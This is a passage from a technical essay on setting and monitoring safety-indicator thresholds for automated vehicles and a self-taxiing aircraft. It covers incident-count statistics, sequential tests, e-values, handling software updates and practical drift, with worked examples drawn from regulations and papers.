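But eight out of ten is 0.80, which is below 0.825. By that criterion, the barrier should succeed at least nine times, so the threshold should be one failure. Ten operations are also so few that the result will often depend on luck.

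The exposure is a bigger problem because Denney and Pai count every operation without a failed disengagement as a success, yet the aircraft in their example needs this barrier only in the 5% of operations when it can't see the markings. A failover that never worked would then fail about once in 20 operations, well within a limit of two in ten. The exposure ought to be ten occasions on which the aircraft needed the barrier, which would take about 200 operations to collect.

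Like any limit derived from test results, this one can show only whether the barrier works as well in service as it did in the tests, not whether 75% is good enough. If the failover had worked in only 40% of the tests, the same method would have produced a threshold based on that rate.

### Human drivers as a baseline

Every top-down method needs a number at the top, and for self-driving vehicles it usually comes from the existing risk on the roads. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. A European Union regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on current accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

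Hours are an awkward measure of exposure for vehicles because a fixed hourly limit allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. The European limit allows one death per billion kilometres at an average of 100 km/h and four at 25 km/h. Gottschalk and colleagues cite German figures for 2019 of 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres on motorways and 4.0 on all roads. A shuttle bus averaging 25 km/h could therefore meet the limit while killing as many people per kilometre as German traffic overall, which is a weak standard for such a slow vehicle.

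The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, publishes guidance on choosing these limits. It advises manufacturers to compare their vehicles with human driving in similar conditions, but notes that crash records are hard to break down by those conditions, that databases record severity in different ways, and that the worst crashes are rare.

The JRC also notes that the indicative figure does not account for the performance of competent and careful drivers, although the regulation tells manufacturers to consider this where data exist. The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at their phones, so a vehicle could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

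Nobody has a crash database for competent and careful drivers alone. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on the UN rules describes such a driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determined the concept and allowed for national differences. No approach would be considered better than another. This is probably realistic, but thresholds could vary between manufacturers, as they can under UL 4600.

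### A minimum, a goal and a margin

NASA uses two limits, whereas the taxiing example has one. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that the agency sets a maximum tolerable probability of losing the crew for a new spacecraft's first flights, and a lower probability as the long-term goal. The programme has to keep making the spacecraft safer until it reaches the goal.

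A spacecraft within its limit must also be as safe as reasonably practicable, which means engineers should make it safer if they can do so without a disproportionate loss of performance, money or time. A single fixed threshold gives them no reason to improve safety further once they have met it. The JRC likewise suggests that manufacturers of automated vehicles could tighten their criteria over time.

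NASA's approach also allows for risks that a budget misses because its list of causes is never complete. Dezfuli and colleagues cite a study of the Space Shuttle, which found that the risk from unknown or underappreciated scenarios was initially at least three times the risk from those engineers properly understood. They therefore subtract a margin for such scenarios from the tolerable risk and compare the calculated risk with what remains.

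Suppose the highest tolerable risk of losing the crew is one in 100 per mission, and the unknown part of the risk is three times the known part. The calculated risk must then be no more than one in 400. NASA can reduce the margin as it learns more about the spacecraft from flights and tests. For a new type of system, the size of the margin is partly a guess, but leaving the margin out is a worse guess because it assumes the unknown risk is zero.

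### Limits in several dimensions

A threshold can also be a safety envelope, a boundary around the safe combinations of several quantities. The European Union's rule for a car that cuts in front of an automated vehicle is a good example. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment when the other car cuts in, is above a limit that depends on how fast the gap is closing. This formula reproduces the values in the regulation:

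time limit = v/(2b) + d + u/2

In this formula, v is the closing speed in metres per second, b is the strongest braking, d is the delay before braking starts and u is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, b is 6 m/s², d is 0.1 seconds and u is 0.3 seconds. If some passengers are standing or unbelted, the regulation uses 2.4 m/s² for b and 0.12 seconds for u.

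| Closing speed | Time limit, belted passengers | Time limit, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

A developer could attach an indicator to the claim that the vehicle avoids every such collision it is required to avoid. One collision above the time limit would be a violation. A flat limit of one second would be wrong at almost every speed. For belted passengers, it would allow some avoidable collisions at 20 km/h and count some unavoidable ones as violations at 60 km/h.

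When a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, the regulation assumes the harder braking even if passengers are standing. Presumably its drafters considered hitting someone worse than making passengers fall. Most people would agree, but that is a value judgment rather than a fact of physics.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Every threshold that starts from an acceptable level of harm depends on the same kind of preference. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from German accident data that humans drive at least 250 million kilometres per death. They then assume that people expect machines to be 10 to 100 times safer, and that perception errors should account for between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk. Depending on the values chosen, the limit on deaths caused by perception errors ranges from one per 5 billion kilometres to one per 250 billion.

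That is a fifty-fold difference from the same accident data. More data would improve the estimate of 250 million kilometres but would not show how much safer a machine should be than a person. Gottschalk and colleagues call their factors ad hoc and ask for ethical research and political debate. They add that even if automated vehicles were 100 times safer, they would still kill about 30 people a year in Germany, compared with about four killed by lightning.

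A survey could measure how much risk people say they would accept. Someone would still have to make value judgements about whether passengers' views should count as much as those of pedestrians, who share the risk without using the vehicle, and how much money and convenience to give up for each life saved. An average death rate also does not show who bears the risk.

Who makes the judgement varies by field. In civil aviation, regulation and the approval process generally establish the acceptable risk, and Denney and Pai do not cover how to set it in their paper. Under the European rules, the manufacturer defines its own criteria and has to justify them to the authority that approves the vehicle, while UL 4600 leaves the choice to the developer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that developers of AI models may face the added difficulty of several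 conflicting thresholds.

At NASA, the unit that has to meet a safety requirement argues that it has met it, and the unit above argues that the requirement is right. A company writing its own safety case can easily combine these two jobs, and it is then tempted to choose a limit it already meets. It could at least state the acceptable risk as a separate claim in the safety case, and say who chose it and why. A critic who thinks that ten times safer than a human driver is not enough could then challenge that claim directly, without having to dispute how many pedestrians the camera misses.

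## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A limit of one incident per 100 million km applies to the underlying rate, the rate a fleet would have if it drove the same way for an extremely long time. Nobody can observe that rate directly. A developer can only count incidents over a limited distance, and the count depends partly on luck.

Koopman and Kane use this limit as an example in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, but they don't give a rule for deciding whether an incident is one the limit permits or a sign that there have been too many. Probability theory can supply one, though any such rule will sometimes give the wrong answer.

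### Counting incidents in a fleet

If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the expected number of incidents, the rate multiplied by the distance. For a fleet exactly at its budget, m is 1 after 100 million km. The chance of no incidents is e^(−1), or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. The chance of at least two is 26%. If the fleet met its budget, a developer who declared the claim false at the second incident would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

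Waiting for more incidents makes these false alarms rarer, but it also makes it easier to miss a fleet that really is over budget:

| Incidents in 100 million km that set off the alarm | Chance of an alarm, fleet at budget | Chance of an alarm, fleet at three times budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |

With the alarm set at four, a fleet with three times the permitted rate goes undetected 65% of the time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses the standard terms. A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of safe cases it flags, and its power is the share of unsafe cases it flags. Changing the alarm level reduces either false alarms or missed unsafe cases, but increases the other.

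More data reduces both errors. Over 500 million km, the budget allows five incidents. An alarm set at ten incidents has a false alarm rate of about 3% and detects a fleet at three times its budget 93% of the time. It detects a fleet at twice its budget only 54% of the time, so smaller excesses are still hard to detect.

Driving the extra distance takes time. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 170.7 million miles with only riders on board by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, 100 million km takes about four months and 500 million km takes up to 21. A fleet with three times its budgeted rate of incidents would have 15 in 500 million km, ten more than budgeted. The alarm can go off as soon as the tenth incident happens, which on average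 is 330 million km after the count began.

These figures also depend on the assumptions behind the formula. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that software updates and changing environments can violate these assumptions, though they still consider such models a useful approximation. Suppose each faulty map causes incidents in two vehicles, so that incidents always come in pairs, and the pairs occur half as often as single incidents would. The average rate is the same, but the chance of four or more incidents in 100 million km rises from 2% to 9%.

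This arithmetic is unnecessary for a claim that something never happens, because one case refutes it. A single incident can also expose a design flaw, whatever the rate of incidents, as the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian did. Ratiu and colleagues treat every violation of an indicator as a violation of its claim. For a claim about a rate, that is reasonable only if the indicator already allows for chance.

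### Ten tries at a barrier

Denney and Pai's limit of two perception failover failures in ten taxi operations does not allow for chance. Suppose the aircraft needs the barrier on all ten occasions and it works 75% of the time, as it did in the flight tests. The chance that it passes is:

0.75^10 + 10 × 0.25 × 0.75^9 + 45 × 0.25² × 0.75^8 ≈ 0.53

So a barrier that is exactly as good as it was in the tests fails the rule 47% of the time, and one that has deteriorated to 60% passes 17% of the time.

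In Denney and Pai's example, the operators then let the neural network stay in control for longer, and the barrier fails four times in ten operations. That is twice the limit, but an unchanged barrier would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. Denney and Pai sensibly use Bayesian updating to combine the four failures with the earlier test results, rather than treating the failures as conclusive on their own.

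A hundred occasions would give a much better test. If the alarm went off at 33 failures, the false alarm rate would be under 5% for a barrier that works 75% of the time, and the test would detect a fall to 60% about 94% of the time. But the aircraft needs this barrier in only 5% of operations, so collecting that many occasions would take about 2,000 operations in that operating context.

### When nothing has happened

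If no events occur in n trials, the event rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because if the expected number of events were three, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies it to an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

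If the fleet drives 100 million km without an incident, that shows only that its incident rate is probably below three times the budget. Showing that the rate is within budget would take about 300 million km without an incident, and for very rare harms the distance needed is impractical. The record also has to be complete. When a study reports that a drug had no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

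Whether a clean record is enough to pass depends on whether the tester has to show that the vehicle is safe or that it is unsafe. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives an example with 10 million simulated scenarios and an acceptable rate of one severe outcome per 10 million. If the tester starts from the hypothesis that the vehicle is not safe enough, zero severe outcomes gives P = 0.37, far above the 0.05 needed to reject that hypothesis. If the tester instead presumed the vehicle safe until the data showed otherwise, it would pass easily, but that would not prove it safe.

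At the 5% level, a count over 500 million km can therefore have three meanings for the claim that the fleet is within budget:

- Zero or one incident supports the claim.
- Two to nine incidents leave it undecided.
- Ten or more incidents count as evidence that it is false.

If the safety case uses a logic with more than two truth values, one of them can be "undecided". If the only values are true and false, a developer would probably record nine incidents as support for the claim, even though that is nearly twice the budget.

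Demanding proof of safety can also mean rejecting systems that are safe enough. STAT T&E COE (2013), an American centre for defence test planning, criticises a popular rule for testing equipment with a required average time between failures. The rule is to test for three times that long and accept at most one failure. Equipment that exactly meets the requirement passes only 20% of the time, and equipment twice as reliable as required fails the test 44% of the time. In the fleet example, a fleet whose incident rate is half its budget would have zero or one incident in 500 million km only 29% of the time.

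### Looking more than once

So far the developer has fixed a distance in advance and made one decision about it, but in practice data arrive every day and people look at them as they arrive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows that repeated looks make false positives more likely. If a clinical trial compares two equally good treatments and the researchers test the accumulating data at the 5% level at each look, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% if they keep looking indefinitely.

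Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look at the data. With ten looks, testing at about 1% each time keeps the overall false alarm rate near 5%. In his example, a lymphoma trial, tumours responded in 34% of patients on one combination of drugs and 53% on another. That difference would be significant at the 5% level in a single test. With five planned looks, the required level was 1.58%, which the result did not meet, so Pocock calls it interesting but inconclusive.

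This method requires researchers to decide the number of looks beforehand. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes a more flexible version by Lan and DeMets, in which researchers "spend" the permitted false alarm rate as data accumulate. The researchers do not have to fix the dates of the looks in advance, but the dates must not depend on the results.

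A developer can easily break that condition, because it is natural to look just after an incident. Suppose a fleet is exactly at budget, and after each incident the developer looks back over the previous 100 million km. The chance of finding at least one earlier incident there is 63%, so the developer would count two or more incidents 63% of the time, compared with 26% for a stretch of driving chosen in advance. Checking the fleet's history after an incident is still worthwhile, but the alarm levels in the first table are too low for that check.

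Sequential tests are designed for continual looking. Abraham Wald published the best-known one in 1945, and wartime manufacturers used it to check the quality of production. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers it as a replacement for fixed-size tests of automated driving. For the fleet, the developer calculates how much more probable the record would be at three times the budget than at the budget:

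ratio = 3^k × e^(−2x)

Here k is the number of incidents so far and x is the distance in units of 100 million km. Every incident multiplies the ratio by three, and every 100 million km divides it by about 7.4. The developer raises the alarm if the ratio reaches 20 and gives the all-clear if it falls to 1/20. In terms of distance, this means:

| Incidents so far | Alarm if they all happened within | All-clear if the fleet has driven |
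|---|---|---|
| 0 | no alarm | 150 million km |
| 1 | no alarm | 205 million km |
| 2 | no alarm | 260 million km |
| 3 | 15 million km | 315 million km |
| 4 | 70 million km | 370 million km |
| 5 | 125 million km | 424 million km |

The chance of each error is at most 5%. On average, the test reaches a decision after roughly 240 million km if the fleet is at three times its budget, and after roughly 310 million km if it is exactly at budget. The all-clear means only that the record fits the budget much better than it fits three times the budget, so a fleet at twice its budget could get either result. Cases in between also tend to take longest to decide. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is why few clinical trials have used Wald's test.

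A developer who wants to keep monitoring can drop the all-clear and use only the alarm. The chance that a fleet within its budget ever reaches a ratio of 20 is still at most 5%, however often the developer checks. The ratio is an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid under continuous monitoring. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values because checking results repeatedly invalidates an ordinary fixed-sample test. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a similar method for AI models in use, which combines a few verified labels with many synthetic ones to put a lower bound on the risk so far, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

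### Many indicators

Testing many indicators at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing one indicator many times does. If a safety case has 100 independent indicators, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there will be five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Even a modest number of comparisons can substantially raise the chance of a false positive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes how Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles, and later over 56.7 million miles, split into eleven types of crash. Eleven independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 43% of the time. A surprising result for one crash type therefore calls for caution, but this is no reason to dismiss the results as a whole, since the first comparison had already found 80% fewer crashes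 with reported injuries.

The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted false alarm rate among the indicators. With 100 indicators, each gets 0.05%. In the fleet example, the alarm threshold over 500 million km would rise from ten incidents to 15, and the chance of detecting a fleet at three times its budget would fall from 93% to 53%. The correction works even when the indicators are related, but it can then be stricter than necessary, for example because fog may set off several sensor indicators together.

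*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* points out that e-values need no such correction, because their average is also a valid e-value. But averaging can make a problem in a single indicator harder to detect. If only one of 100 indicators has gone wrong and the other e-values are close to zero, its e-value must reach about 2,000 to bring the average up to 20.

Pocock suggests giving one outcome priority and using the others as an informal check. For a safety case, it makes more sense to set the alarm level by what the alarm leads to. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) describes a trigger as a level that starts an evaluation or some other action, and says that reaching it is not necessarily a sign of failure. A loose limit is fine for starting an investigation, because a developer can tolerate a few unnecessary ones. Declaring a claim false or taking a fleet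 off the road requires stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is so serious that waiting for that evidence would be reckless.

### Writing the rule down before the data arrive

These error rates hold only if the developer chose the rule without knowing the results. A developer who has already seen nine incidents can find a reason to set the alarm at ten, so that it doesn't go off. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 22 of the 38 investigators who answered the question had no rule for stopping early, although most looked at their results during the trial. Drug regulators now expect more advance planning. The European Medicines Agency's guideline *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers changes based on interim results only if the researchers specified them beforehand.

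Aviation has a simple version of this. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets the alert levels for a coming year from the previous years' rates. Its example uses rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The alert levels are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, or 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Because they are set in advance, nobody can adjust them to suit the new figures. But they depend only on past performance, so an airline with an erratic record gets more generous limits. In the example, two of the four past years had already reached 3.5, the lowest alert level.

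The rule also has to define what to count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles, but cautions that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. Definitions can also change in the developer's favour. In Denney and Pai's aircraft example, the metric still counts failures against the original requirement when the operators relax the barrier. If the metric changed along with the barrier, the indicator could stay true while the aircraft became less safe.

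For the fleet, a written rule might look like this:

- **Claim:** the fleet has no more than one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million km of driverless operation in cities.
- **Count:** every contact between a vehicle and a pedestrian, whoever was at fault.
- **Exposure:** the next 500 million km, in five blocks of 100 million km. All driverless city driving counts, and no other driving does.
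- **Investigation:** begins at the second collision in any block.
- **Verdict:** the claim is false at the tenth collision. If there are zero or one by the end, the data support it. Otherwise it remains undecided.
- **Errors:** at exactly the budgeted rate, the chance of a false verdict against the claim is 3%. At three times that rate, the chance of missing the violation is 7%.
- **Disputed cases:** a reviewer who has not seen the running total decides whether a contact counts.

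Under this rule, a fleet exactly at its budget has a 78% chance of at least one unnecessary investigation. A developer who wants fewer unnecessary investigations can start them at the third collision instead, but has to make that choice before the count begins. If the rule changes later, the safety case should keep the old version with its results, and the new version should apply only to future driving.

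## Following an indicator over time

The fleet in that example may need 21 months to drive 500 million km. In that time, its developer will probably update the software several times, send vehicles to new districts and replace some sensors, and the fleet will drive through at least one winter. Any of these changes can turn a true indicator false. An indicator can also turn false when nothing has changed, because the rate was too high from the start but looked lower in the early months by luck.

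*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* separates metrics related to time from those related to a version. Version metrics, such as significant defects per thousand lines of code, are easy to follow because they change only when the code does. To follow an incident rate, the developer has to decide which stretch of driving to count, how to measure exposure, and what to do when the software changes partway through.

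### How a long window hides a recent rise

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) expect 6 to 12 months to be a reasonable period for collecting data, depending on the operating context and the distance driven. A serious change could go unnoticed within a period that long.

Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres a month, and its safety case allows an average of 12 near misses per million kilometres. For a year the fleet has eight near misses a month. Then a software update makes the vehicles brake later, and the number jumps to 20.

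| Months since the update | Latest month | Average of last 3 months | Average of last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 13 |

The 12-month average stays within the limit for four months after the update. By the time it exceeds the limit, the fleet has had 100 near misses, compared with the 40 expected at the old rate. The three-month average crosses the limit in the second month, and the monthly figure crosses it at once. But monthly figures are noisy, and even at the old rate about 6% of months would have more than 12 near misses by chance. A sensible compromise is to use a short window with a loose limit to catch sudden jumps, and a long window with a tight limit to catch small, lasting rises.

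The window should cover a fixed amount of exposure, such as kilometres driven, rather than a fixed number of months. Otherwise a fleet that drives half as much in winter will seem to become safer. Distance is not always the best measure of exposure. For vehicles that run red lights, Perren and colleagues suggest counting the signal-controlled junctions they pass. If a vehicle runs one light in 10,000 and moves from a suburb with one signal per kilometre to a centre with three, its violations per kilometre triple although it drives no worse. A developer may need the rate per junction to judge how well the vehicle behaves and the rate per kilometre to judge how much danger it brings to the street.

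For some hazards the amount of time matters more than the number of events. Perren and colleagues point out that one spell of driving too close to another vehicle could take up 1% of a trip or 20%. Both would count as one event.

### Whether a software update restarts the count

UL 4600 requires developers to record which configuration their data came from, but they still have to decide how far data from an old version support claims about a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Models that predict how failures decline from one version to the next may help, but for machine-learning components, according to the document, using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because machine-learning models are so hard to explain.

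A strict rule leaves very little evidence about rare harms. Perren and colleagues calculate that 100 low-speed vehicles, driving day and night at 20 mph, would need almost 35 years without a death to show that they are no deadlier than traffic on British urban roads. No version of the software will last that long. They expect updates to come too often to collect enough data even on ordinary collisions.

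Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the "all-or-nothing" habit of either keeping old evidence in full or throwing it away. In their example, the season changes from winter to summer while the vehicle and roads stay the same. The claim is that the vehicle fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Confidence in the claim is calculated as the lowest value given by any set of prior beliefs that fits the assessor's statements. Calculated this way, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure support the claim about as much as 120 summer scenarios without one.

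That example leaves out software updates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a new version and a new city in the same way. To support the claim that version A is 100 times safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence, A must drive 69 million miles without a death. Version B needs 170 million miles to support the same claim, even if A has already driven its 69 million and the assessor is 80% confident that B is safer than A. B needs more miles because the assessor had some prior confidence that A's engineers had met their safety goal, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably better than A. If the assessor were certain that B was safer, all of A's miles would count for B too. The value of the old evidence therefore depends on how sure the developer can be that an update has made nothing worse, which is hard to establish for a retrained neural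 network.

A developer can also limit how much depends on the new version at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages. The confidence gained so far limits the size of each stage, and safe driving in that stage helps to justify the next.

Both calculations above assume a clean record. A record with incidents needs a different rule, because restarting the count at every update would make the alarm almost useless. A fleet that drives 25 million km a month and is updated monthly would average ten incidents between updates only if its incident rate were about 40 times its budget. A developer should therefore discount old safe kilometres but keep old incidents in the count until there is good evidence that an update has removed their cause.

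### Practical drift

Unlike software updates, which have dates, some changes are so gradual that nobody records them. Scott Snook coined the term "practical drift" in his analysis of how two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were accidentally shot down, killing 26 peacekeepers. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes his definition, the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, which Uniting Aviation hosts, cites Snook's view that such drift is inevitable in any system, however carefully it is designed.

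Denney and Pai apply the idea to safety margins. People loosen a safeguard a little to improve performance, and when no harm follows, they treat the new practice as safe and loosen something else, without intending to evade the rules. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier. Because accidents are rare even at several times the accepted risk, a lagging indicator may stay true while the margins shrink.

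Their self-taxiing aircraft shows how this could happen. The operators let the neural network steer for longer to free the runway sooner. That may be reasonable on a large, dry runway in clear weather, but the example's data come from operations at dusk on a wet runway, and they show perception failover failing four times in ten.

Denney and Pai combine these results with the 24 successes and eight failures from the flight tests. With a beta distribution, the update only requires adding the new successes and failures to the old:

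- Before: 24/(24 + 8) = 0.75
- After: (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.714

They also revise their estimate of how often the centreline markings are invisible. The prior estimate was 5%, weighted as 200 observations. Four failures of the barrier mean the markings were invisible at least four times, so the new estimate is (10 + 4)/(200 + 10), or 6.7%. They then put both figures into the model of how an overrun develops to get a new probability of harm.

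The operators then let the aircraft stray further from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose that the braking now works about 96% of the time. Judging by the jump in the result, it previously failed about a tenth as often.

| | Baseline | Failover loosened | Braking loosened too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruns per 100,000 taxi operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | about 24 |
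| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |
| Risk category | low | low | no longer meets the target |

The risk ratio is the current estimated probability of harm divided by the approved baseline, here 2.39/1.60 ≈ 1.49. After the first change, the barrier's own indicator is in violation and the risk has risen by about half, but the category is still "low". Denney and Pai say the unchanged category suggests that the change may be acceptably safe, and then use the ratio to show that the risk is nevertheless rising. The ratio is the better warning because several such changes can occur before the risk leaves a broad category, and by then the margin may be gone.

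They also propose fitting a line to successive risk ratios, so that the slope shows whether risk is rising and how fast. An upward slope can reveal drift while every individual value is still acceptable. But the ratio doesn't show whether the baseline was safe, and this baseline was already 16 times the target.

The numbers are only illustrations, but the calculation uses the ten operations inconsistently. It treats all ten as occasions when the barrier was needed when updating the estimate for the barrier, but counts only the four failures when updating the estimate for the markings. If the markings were invisible all ten times, the estimate for them should be 9.5%. If they were invisible only four times, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and its estimated reliability should fall to 24/36, or 67%. Either correction makes the increase in risk larger.

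### Why the estimate responds slowly

The barrier worked in only six of the ten operations, yet its estimated reliability fell by less than four percentage points. This is because the 32 flight tests have more than three times the weight of the ten operations, although they measured the barrier before anyone loosened it.

If the barrier kept working 60% of the time, it would take 64 uses to bring the estimate down to 65%. With 320 flight tests and the same proportion of successes, the first ten uses would lower the estimate only from 75% to 74.5%, and reaching 65% would take 640 uses. Thorough testing before release makes the starting estimate more accurate, but it also makes the estimate slower to reflect a change.

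The calculation even becomes more certain after the change. For s successes and f failures, the variance of a beta distribution is:

s × f / ((s + f)² × (s + f + 1))

This gives a variance of 0.0057 before the update and 0.0047 after it. The formula printed in the paper appears to omit the factor f, but the paper's values agree with the standard formula. The variance falls because the method assumes the barrier has a single, fixed reliability, so every result, even a surprising one, counts as more information about the same barrier.

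One remedy is to give old results less weight. With the flight tests at half weight, the estimate would be (12 + 6)/(16 + 10), or 69%. Like a shorter window, discounting makes the estimate respond faster to both real changes and runs of bad luck.

### Changes in the system and changes around it

Denney and Pai use "practical drift" only for changes within the system and call changes outside it "operating environment drift". The two need different responses, because tightening a barrier cannot change conditions such as the weather. Their example includes both. Loosening the failover raised its estimated chance of failure from 25% to 28.6%, an increase of one seventh, while the estimate for invisible markings rose by a third. Most of the increase in risk after the first change therefore comes from the runway and the weather rather than from the operators' actions.

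A single overall rate can hide whether a system or its operating conditions have changed. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and ten in 1,000 in fog. In autumn, the share of pedestrians in fog rises from 5% to 20%, which raises the overall rate from 1.45 to 2.8 misses per 1,000, although the detector has not changed. Over the winter, an update doubles the detector's miss rate in fog to 20 per 1,000. In spring, the share in fog falls back to 5%, and the overall rate drops to 1.95 even though the detector is now worse than it was in autumn.

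*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) deals with this by keeping a separate estimate for each situation. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations, each with its own count of successes and failures. When the situation is uncertain, the observation is divided between the possible ones according to their probability. A failure with an 80% chance of having happened in rain would add 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure, and tracks how much of that figure comes from situations with little data.

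In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, the estimates for all eight situations converged towards the true values. Herd and colleagues also tried the method on an object detector, YOLOv12, using driving images from the BDD100K dataset. These are some of the results for detecting people:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
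| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The detector performs poorly in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure does not show. The 25% estimate is very rough because it is based on only 22 people, and it ranges from 22% to 28% depending on the prior assumption. But a detector that really found 65% of people in these conditions would almost never miss 17 out of 22, unless the misses were closely related, for example because many of the people were in the same few images.

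Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, so dividing the data this finely will leave most situations with almost no examples. There was only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. From that example, CUBICS estimates a detection rate of 33%, which mostly reflects the prior. This is better than reporting 0%, provided that readers also see the estimate's uncertainty.

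CUBICS handles changes in the environment better than changes in the system. If fog becomes more common, the weights can change while the estimate for fog stays the same. But the method assumes the failure rate within each situation is constant, and it never discounts old observations. As Herd and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates can become overconfident if the detector's performance drifts. The test on real images used a fixed dataset, so it shows that the method can separate situations but not that it can track a detector's performance over months of use.

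### Which sub-claims to follow

A developer can't follow every claim in a large safety case equally closely. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing the claims that experts are least certain about. Experts rate how far they accept each claim at the bottom of the tree of claims, and how much information they have to support that judgement. The method converts these ratings into values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one, and carries them up the tree to the top claim. Engineers then look for defeaters to the bottom claims whose uncertainty is above a set tolerance. Where only data from the road can settle a doubt, they define an indicator.

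Laxman and colleagues apply this to a function that steers a vehicle through roadworks. With a tolerance of 0.2, three of the five lowest claims need attention. One is that the vehicle first detects an object early enough to avoid it, for which the experts' ratings give a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The analysis ends with four leading indicators:

- how often the vehicle first detects an object too late
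- how often a controller's output goes above its maximum
- how often that output goes below its minimum
- how often the vehicle starts an emergency manoeuvre without having identified the scenario.

The safety case calls for a moving window to monitor the controller's output but doesn't specify the window's length. The thresholds are symbols without values, and Laxman and colleagues leave field data to future work. The study therefore offers a way to choose what to monitor, but no evidence yet that these four indicators would give useful warning. Expert uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to that choice, because a claim that every expert confidently accepts may still be wrong.

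An indicator's readings can change how much confidence we should have in a claim before they cross any threshold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) demonstrates this in three scenarios where indicator results update the belief and uncertainty attached to a claim while the system is operating.

### Recalibrating leading indicators

Developers can also correct leading indicators by comparing them with lagging ones. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 recommends using this comparison to recalibrate leading metrics continually.

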